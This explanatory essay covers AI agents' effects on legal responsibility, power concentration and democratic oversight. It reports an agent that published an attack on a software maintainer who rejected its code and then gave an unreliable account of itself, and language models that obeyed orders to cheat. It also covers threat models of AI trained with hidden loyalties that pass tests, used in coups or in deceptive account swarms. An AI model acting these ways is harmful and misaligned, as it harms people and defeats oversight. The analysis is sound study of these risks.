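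They think the law needs thick identity too, because suing principals often won't work. The principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful principal cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. When a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the employer, but it cannot punish an AI agent in the same way. They therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and its agents would avoid breaking the law because a fine would leave them with less of both.

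The case for thin identity is much stronger than the case for A-corps. Liability would deter an A-corp only if its agents had stable goals and managed their resources to serve them, which nobody has shown on the scale of an economy. Owners could also put their riskiest agents into A-corps with little money, as some people do with ordinary companies, although Arbel and colleagues would still hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues instead that the law only has to decide how to divide rights and duties among human beings. But his approach also requires someone to know which human being is behind an agent.

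### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how hard that can be. Scott Shambaugh, who describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human contributor who understands the change. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking his character.

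The basic facts are well supported. The rejected code and the article were both public, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described them independently at the time. He also thought the code was clearly AI-generated.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. The Shamblog later reported that the agent's account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence of autonomy. It suggests that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent the agent a single instruction during the first eight hours. The AI Incident Database lists the agent as having "allegedly" published the article.

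The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he says he neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, and he has apologised. Nobody can check these claims without knowing who he is. He had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator left the agent running for six days after the article came out and did not explain why. He could have stopped it during that time, whatever he knew beforehand.

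The agent's account of itself was not useful. The agent wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, and it also claimed to have deployed itself.

Shambaugh contrasts this with how Ars Technica, a technology news site, handled its own error. Its coverage of the story included quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to complain to, and both the site and the reporter had a reputation to lose. The agent's operator risked much less. Shambaugh could ask a court to order the hosting platform to reveal who owned the account, but that costs money and works only if the operator gave his real details.

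### Do people cheat more when they delegate?

A principal who can blame the agent may also ask for things that he would not do himself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with American participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each number. They earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2 and so on, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

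In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose its training data from sets of reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, of 801 people, about half of those given the choice to delegate did so, and the results were very similar to those of the first.

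| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

People were least honest when they could get the program to cheat without explicitly telling it how. The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, because moving the dial even one notch from "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

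Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no clear sign that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human. In a fourth study, on reporting income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines for slightly more cheating, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

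The human and machine agents differed far more. When told to cheat fully, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Machines received 55 instructions to cheat fully in the die task. At the 98% compliance rate of three of the four models, about 54 of those instructions would be obeyed, compared with 14 to 22 at the human rates. Cheating would therefore become two and a half to four times as common even if nobody asked for it more often.

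Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity was not enough for most of the models. Three of the four usually kept cheating in the die task unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. A company could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents in the first study. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people's prosocial behaviour was about the same whether they had chosen to delegate to a language model or it had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation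 can make people more cooperative. It also cites earlier work in which people who delegated to other humans picked the least generous ones.

The more robust finding is that the language models in these experiments usually didn't refuse dishonest orders or testify about them later, both of which a human subordinate can do. However, an agent's logs may preserve better evidence of an order than a conversation between two people would.

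### The reply that there is no gap

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap doesn't exist. In 2021 Daniel Tigard argued that people already hold one another responsible in several ways, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. We can ask someone to justify what happened, or impose a penalty, without proving she foresaw it. The housing company's director did not know about the cancelled repair, but the tenant can still demand that she explain why an agent could cancel it without asking anyone.

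In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In July 2024, a US federal court let a claim go ahead against Workday, which supplies software that screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not find Workday liable, but its ruling suggests that suppliers, and not only their customers, may sometimes have to answer for their products.

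Courts may soon have to decide a much larger case. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety.

Negligence law also offers an answer to Matthias's point about unpredictable machines. The harm usually has to be foreseeable only in kind, not in exactly how it happens. Blycha and colleagues argue that after so many published incidents, anyone who deploys an agent ought to know that it may exceed its instructions. On this view, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent is unpredictable, because it accepted that risk when it deployed the agent. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering agents, but this argument rests on ordinary negligence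 law, not on that system.

Legislators could go further and make deployers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question and worry that firms may be unable to manage or insure the risk. But strict liability would compensate victims without anyone having to settle who was to blame.

These replies work well when the victim can identify a company to sue, as Air Canada's customer could and the housing company's tenant can. They help Shambaugh much less, because he doesn't know the operator's name. They also depend on victims knowing that something went wrong, and customers usually don't know when they are overpaying because two pricing agents have stopped competing.

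### Blame, payment and the power to change things

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who is morally to blame, who pays, and who can change the system. Matthias was mainly asking about blame, while the court cases are mainly about payment. The three questions can have quite different answers, even in a single case.

| Case | Who is to blame | Who pays | Who can change the system |
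|---|---|---|---|
| The cancelled repair | Several people, each a little | The housing company, at least at first | The housing company, the software firm and the data company |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Perhaps no individual | Air Canada | Air Canada |
| The attack on Shambaugh | The operator, at least for leaving the agent running | Nobody, while he remains anonymous | The operator |
| The Hugging Face breach | Disputed; OpenAI let the tests continue after early warnings | Still open | OpenAI |

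Air Canada's case was easy because the airline both paid and could correct the chatbot. In the tenant's case, the data company could correct its records at the lowest cost, but it pays only if the tenant wins a claim against his landlord, the landlord then wins one against the software firm, and the software firm wins one against the data company.

Suppose the tenant's losses are £20,000 and each claim has an 80% chance of succeeding. The data company then pays an average of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × £20,000, or £10,240. If preventing each such accident costs £12,000, the company saves money by leaving its records out of date. If the tenant could sue the company directly with the same 80% chance of success, the company would expect to pay £16,000, and updating the records would be cheaper.

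## Could AI agents concentrate power in fewer hands?

The language models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments usually obeyed orders to cheat that most people refused. This difference could matter far more in a government or an army, because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to sign the papers, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Company owners depend on people too, since workers can strike or leave.

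This dependence has also affected what ordinary people get from the state. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows earlier economists in arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. If AI agents can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, elites will have less reason to listen to anyone else. They could use agents to seize power, or they could gain it through ordinary economic change.

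### Seizing power with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people across a broad range of work could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. They name three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* attributes this danger to the command structure. If an army trains its systems to be loyal to a particular official, he can use them for anything, including a coup. This arrangement doesn't have to be secret and may look like an ordinary chain of command.

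Someone inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to pass every test while secretly serving that person. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might buy a compromised system years later. 80,000 Hours thinks outsiders would find such loyalties especially hard to detect if one company's AI were much more sophisticated than everyone else's.

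A few officials or executives with exclusive access to the best available AI could use it to plan, design weapons and break into computers, while everyone who might oppose them had only weaker systems. They could do this even if the AI wasn't designed to be loyal to them in particular. They would also need far fewer people to help them than in the past. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

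The fewer people an unlawful order depends on, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If agents replace 45 of them, the chance that the other five all comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many, and a commander who expects trouble will choose units he trusts. In the extreme case, everyone copies the first person to decide, so there is a 95% chance that they all comply, whether there are 50 of them or five, and replacing people with agents makes no difference. In the illustration, any one refusal also stops the plan. If the plan can survive five refusals out of 50, it goes ahead about 96% of the time even when people decide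 independently. Large numbers are therefore a strong check only when many people can each block the plan and they don't all copy the same person.

AI agents could in principle be a stronger check on unlawful orders than people are, because a model that reliably refused such orders would do so in every government office and military unit that used it. But a model trained to obey would comply just as widely. The decision whether to refuse, which many officials and soldiers used to make separately, would belong to whoever trains the model or has the authority to replace it.

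No known coup has relied on AI in this way, and there are reasons to doubt that one will soon. Agents can break into computer systems, but holding a city still takes mostly human troops. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and hopes that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons. It also warns that rivalry between states could rush armies into adopting these weapons, and that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Even a successful coup would capture only one government, far short of control over every important decision in the world.

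### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. According to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. The intelligence curse is what happens when AI replaces workers and removes the financial reason to look after them.

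Suppose a government spends £10,000 on a pupil's education, and this raises her lifetime earnings by £50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets £15,000 back, so the spending pays for itself. If competition from AI reduces the gain in earnings to £20,000, the government gets back only £6,000. The education is still worth more than it costs, because the pupil keeps the other £14,000, but the government loses £4,000.

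The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has less need for a healthy, educated population to tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Taxes on AI companies reaching shares like these would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

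Their own examples show that the outcome isn't fixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers tend to keep the money for a small circle and that their policies depend on what they think threatens their rule.

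This makes the second reason, the threat to a ruler's power, very important. Carvalho argues that AI could weaken that threat too. He cites research that found local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems reduced it. A ruler with such tools and no need for taxable workers would have little to fear from neglecting people. Norway is a more hopeful case, because it has large oil revenues but also elections that can remove the government. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) likewise says that AI can spread its benefits widely or concentrate them among a few owners, depending on the institutions around it.

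In the worst case Carvalho describes, which he calls a tail risk, a few AI companies backed by the US government absorb much of the world economy. They could borrow cheaply, buy their suppliers and customers, and exploit firms that had come to depend on them. If the housing company replaced staff who cost £1 million a year with agents that cost £200,000, the supplier could later raise its price to nearly £1 million before hiring people again became cheaper. The supplier could do this only if no rival offered an agent about as good.

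He also thinks states could find it hard to tax the winners. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and pays cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes the profits, wages and purchases. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, the state would have few transactions left to tax.

These changes have not gone far. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers by AI, although employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. That may be an early sign of lost bargaining power, or it may mostly affect how people start their careers. Either way, the economy is far from being able to do without workers, as both Carvalho's scenario and the intelligence curse require.

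### Who has the strongest systems now?

Ownership of computing power is already quite concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Not all of this is for AI, and the companies rent much of their capacity to others, though those customers can lose access. Chip production is even more concentrated. Carvalho reported in early 2025 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print them.

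The lead in AI models changes hands more easily. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into one index. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. No company can count on keeping such a lead for long, which is evidence that none has already pulled away. But if the lead keeps passing between the same two or three companies, everyone else still depends on them.

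Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) covers one of the best, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46.3 on the same index by Xiaomi's own account. That is about 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 below the models that led three weeks earlier. The gap in points is hard to convert into months, but open models have caught up quickly before. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1.

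Because of R1, Carvalho considers cheap, widely available AI much more likely than before. If small organisations can run powerful models on their own computers, AI companies can't coerce them by threatening to cut them off, and every country can have its own systems. But he says this might not last, because the best applications may need a lot of computing power to run as well as to train, and governments may restrict open models for security reasons. Profits could also move to companies that build services on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

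Public rankings also miss whatever companies keep private. OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. How much this adds to the risk of concentrated power depends on who can see what the testers do.

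Competition and open models would help most against exclusive access and hidden loyalties. A rival company or a foreign government with comparable AI would have a better chance of exposing a compromised system or resisting an attack. Competition and open models would do much less to stop a head of state from equipping his army with obedient agents, because he needs only one willing supplier, and an open model might be enough. They also wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power, because if AI can do most jobs, making it cheap and plentiful gives employers less reason to hire people. Carvalho says this part of his argument does not depend on a few companies dominating the market.

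### Agents for people without lawyers or lobbyists

The most hopeful reply is that agents could give ordinary people help that only the rich can now afford. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a payment or a limit that left both sides better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal costs too much. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks personal agents could remove most of that cost.

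In one of his examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition to name a price. Suppose the pollution would do £100 of harm to each resident. Nobody would pay a lawyer £5,000 to prevent that, so today the factory may face no organised opposition. But if joining the coalition costs each resident £1, together they can contest £1 million of harm for £10,000.

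Some residents might hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes that each resident privately tell the software the lowest payment they would accept, and that the software combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Residents would have little to gain by exaggerating, because they would risk losing the deal, and everyone gets the same payment if it goes through.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary markets. Someone who buys a home once a decade usually faces professionals who do deals every day. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give her the negotiating power of a frequent buyer. It could also read every review and collect dozens of quotes at almost no extra cost. This has obvious appeal for people who need advice but can't pay for it. A good lawyer can take only so many clients, whereas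 a company can copy a good agent for each new customer.

Some evidence supports the idea. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic help with job applications significantly increased applicants' chances of being hired. But part of that advantage could disappear once every applicant has the same help. Employers could also receive more applications than they can read, and Shahidi and colleagues list this kind of congestion among the likely drawbacks of agents.

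Larger schemes are mostly still plans. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for ARIA, a British public funding agency, in which agents would act as people's "faithful representatives" in negotiations. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, inspired partly by Krier's essay, in which agents will help attendees at a gathering to meet, arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. The experiment may show whether agents represent people accurately, but it will be less useful for learning how well they do against an opponent with far more money.

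### Is access to an agent enough?

Extra computing power gives an opponent more of an advantage in some tasks than in others. A tenant's agent can compare a bill with his lease and find an overcharge. The landlord's agent may have a hundred times as much computing power, but that does not change the terms of the lease. But in a lawsuit over thousands of documents, the landlord could use the extra power to search for more arguments and respond to everything the tenant files.

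Economists often describe contests of this kind with a simple formula. If one side puts in *a* and the other puts in *b*, the first side's chance of winning is

*a*ʳ / ( *a*ʳ + *b*ʳ )

where *r* measures how much extra effort helps. Suppose the landlord uses 100 times as much computing power as the tenant and the two cases are otherwise equally strong. If *r* is 1, the tenant wins about 1% of the time. If *r* is 0.5, he wins 9% of the time, and if it is 0.1, he wins 39%. There seem to be no measurements of *r* for disputes between AI agents, so it isn't known which of these figures is closest.

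Even a 9% chance is better than none if the tenant would otherwise have dropped the matter. But the landlord's costs fall too. The landlord might use agents to contest every repair and pursue every small debt, including many that were not worth a clerk's time before. A tenant could have a better chance in each dispute and still be worse off because he faces so many of them.

People also depend on the company that supplies their agent. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* notes that customers cannot see how an agent was designed, whether it found the best offer or whether it has a reason to promote sponsored products. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if suppliers must build their own models to succeed, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models. One company could then supply both the tenant's agent and the landlord's. Carvalho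 adds that someone who had fallen out of favour might find it hard to prove that a supplier had weakened his agent. A tenants' association could reduce this danger by running its own open model, though it would still have to pay for the computing power.

Bargaining also works only for people who have something the other side wants or cannot take. In Coase's example, the law decides whether the factory must pay the residents for permission to pollute or the residents must pay the factory to stop. If the factory has the right to pollute, a poor neighbourhood may be unable to raise the money, however much its residents value clean air and however well their agents negotiate. Krier partly allows for this by proposing that communities settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments, but someone still has to make the result binding on the factory.

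Krier also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. The residents could negotiate an excellent agreement, and a government that no longer needs their taxes or labour could then cancel it. Personal agents are therefore most promising for people who already have enforceable rights but cannot afford to use them, such as customers with small claims or tenants waiting for repairs. They offer much less protection against a ruler who can ignore the courts, because agents can organise a protest or a legal challenge but cannot make soldiers or police refuse orders.

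## Could AI agents weaken democratic oversight?

Democratic oversight requires that elected bodies, courts and voters can see a public decision, get an explanation they can check, contest the decision and have it reversed. They can lose this control even if the government never defies them, because they may not find out what it is doing, or may learn too late to change anything. If a council stops someone's housing benefit, the claimant needs a letter that gives the real reason and a tribunal that can overrule the council. Voters need to be able to remove councillors who keep getting such decisions wrong.

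In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, and institutions turn these into decisions, which they explain so that citizens can respond. Agents could break the loop from inside the government by taking over officials' work, or from outside by flooding the government with messages. They could also change faster than legislators can respond.

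### Robodebt

Many public officials have discretion, meaning they can use their own judgement within the rules. A benefits officer who sees that a rule would produce an absurd result can ask for more evidence or raise the case with her manager. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice against the people she deals with.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known example of what can happen when software takes over such work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on it in July 2023. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only the total for a longer period. The scheme divided this total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

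Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It sends her a bill for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

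Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme largely dropped this step and left people to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with records several years old. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people.

Many people objected. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected debts calculated this way. An appeal against those rulings would have put the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, in a Federal Court case over one woman's debt.

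An officer who asked for payslips would have corrected the student's debt without having to persuade anyone senior that the policy was wrong. Automation removed that protection from each case. Officials could still object, but their objections had to go through the people running the scheme, so a lack of officials to object does not fully explain Robodebt.

### What agents would add

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not an AI agent. It fits the first of five categories in the typology by Rystrøm and colleagues, hand-coded systems, in which people write the rules directly into the software. This moves discretion from the officials who handle cases to those who design the system. The other categories are systems that learn rules experts can inspect, systems that learn rules experts cannot inspect, general-purpose models, and agents.

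An agent might have treated the student better, because it could have written to her employer, read the payslips and noticed that she earned nothing while she was on benefits. But Rystrøm and colleagues say that no existing test accurately measures how well agents do administrative work. New York City's chatbot for business owners, a simpler system than an agent, wrongly told them that they could take some of their workers' tips.

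An agent's mistakes could also be harder to find. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, so once lawyers understood it, they could show that a whole class of debts was unlawful. An agent might accept a bank statement from one person and reject the same evidence from another. It could write each of them a convincing explanation that did not reflect how it had decided.

With older systems, a reviewer can ask whether a particular decision was correct. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents require oversight of the whole process while it is running, because responsibility no longer attaches to a single decision. For example, an agent might misread a letter on Monday, record the wrong income on Tuesday and suspend a payment on Friday. Someone who checks only the suspension will miss the error, because the suspension agrees with the income the agent recorded in the file.

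The department that runs an AI agent, or its contractor, can watch it work, but courts and parliaments usually act later. Reviewing agents while they run, rather than afterwards, therefore weakens democratic oversight unless courts and parliaments can get a record of the agent's steps and of who was supervising them.

Some officials want AI to help write rules as well as apply them. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, as Ascher (2026) discusses in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Officials thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's chief lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Staff feared that their job would be to proofread the output.

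Ascher, who is critical of the plan, points out that US courts can strike down a regulation if the agency has not explained it reasonably. This check is important because it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. But someone has to bring the case, and a judge has to read an explanation that is often hundreds of pages long. If a department issued ten times as many rules and its opponents could afford no more lawsuits than before, courts would review a much smaller share of the rules.

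### Floods of public comments

Members of the public can overload a government too. Writing a comment or filing an appeal takes effort, so officials normally receive few enough to read. Agents remove much of that effort and can send many different, well-written messages at almost no cost. Officials often have a legal duty to deal with each one.

The problem is older than AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists sent US election offices so many records requests after the 2020 election that staff in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had less time to run elections.

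The clearest case in which a flood of comments may have changed a decision comes from Southern California. In June 2025, the region's air pollution authority was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 and $50 respectively. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees, compared with the handful that an agenda item usually attracts. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, according to Canary Media. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) later reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns.

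It isn't clear that AI wrote the messages. CiviClick's chief executive said it did not, and that the company had contacted more than half a million people to find supporters. The authority's security staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Only five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all supposed senders who knew nothing could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

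No one knows whether the comments decided the vote. People inside the authority thought the comments almost certainly had an influence, and because the vote was 7 to 5, one changed vote would have produced a tie. But the consultant who ran the campaign says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The case is good evidence that a regulator could not tell who was sending it comments, but weaker evidence that AI changed the result.

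The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ten residents there said they had not sent the messages that carried their names.

One response is to pay less attention to how many comments arrive. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that US law does not require federal agencies to consider the number, and the main legal question is what arguments people make. The totals were also unreliable, because until September 2026 anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this and raising one count from 310 to over a million by the next day.

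Ignoring how many letters arrive helps against 20,000 copies of one letter, but less against 20,000 letters that make slightly different arguments, because somebody has to work out which arguments are new.

Filtering out AI-written text is also difficult. Suppose 1,000 residents and 20,000 fake senders each submit a comment on a plan, and a filter catches 95% of the fake comments but wrongly removes 5% of the real ones. Officials would be left with 1,000 fake comments and 950 real ones, and would never see what the other 50 residents wrote. A stricter filter would remove more real comments. Agencies could instead charge fees or require complicated forms, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that this would mainly exclude people with less time and money.

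Once everyone can have an AI agent write for them, officials can no longer infer from a long and careful letter that the sender knows or cares much about the subject. Checking identities would stop people from writing in someone else's name, but it would not solve this problem.

### Can AI out-argue people?

Agents can also try to change what voters think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something non-political.

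The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and had a strong incentive to try hard because they could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
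| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

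A separate experiment tested whether AI could also change behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but most of the shift in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and in the charity experiment they did not detect any effect on a new donation decision.

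Participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its agent. If one voter in fifty talked to it for 14 minutes, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.25 points, and only 0.04 points of that shift would remain ten months later. This could matter in a very close vote, but getting people's attention would probably be harder than persuading them.

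Rival campaigns can use the same models, so some of the effects may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models would still have influence, because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

### One operator who looks like a crowd

AI agents may be able to sway people without long conversations by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities over time, work toward a shared goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, which made them easier to detect.

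The main danger is a false appearance of independent agreement. Suppose 11 neighbours independently judge a factual question, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time, so their agreement is worth taking seriously. But if one person runs 11 accounts posing as neighbours, the accounts represent at most one opinion, and that person may be lying, so a reader who believes they are separate people will trust them far too much.

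Earlier influence campaigns give reason to doubt how well AI-run ones would work. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome some of the limits of relying on human staff, but they present the harms to democracy as possibilities that depend on how platforms, the media and governments respond.

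Platforms could look for accounts that act together instead of judging whether each post is true. But real campaigners also act together, and swarms could learn to imitate them. A platform might therefore remove posts from a genuine protest, or users might dismiss real people as bots. Some operators may even want others to discover their swarm, because that would give people a reason to distrust everyone else online.

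### Do laws arrive too late?

Governments can pass laws against many of these practices, but lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, from August 2026 to December 2027 for many systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

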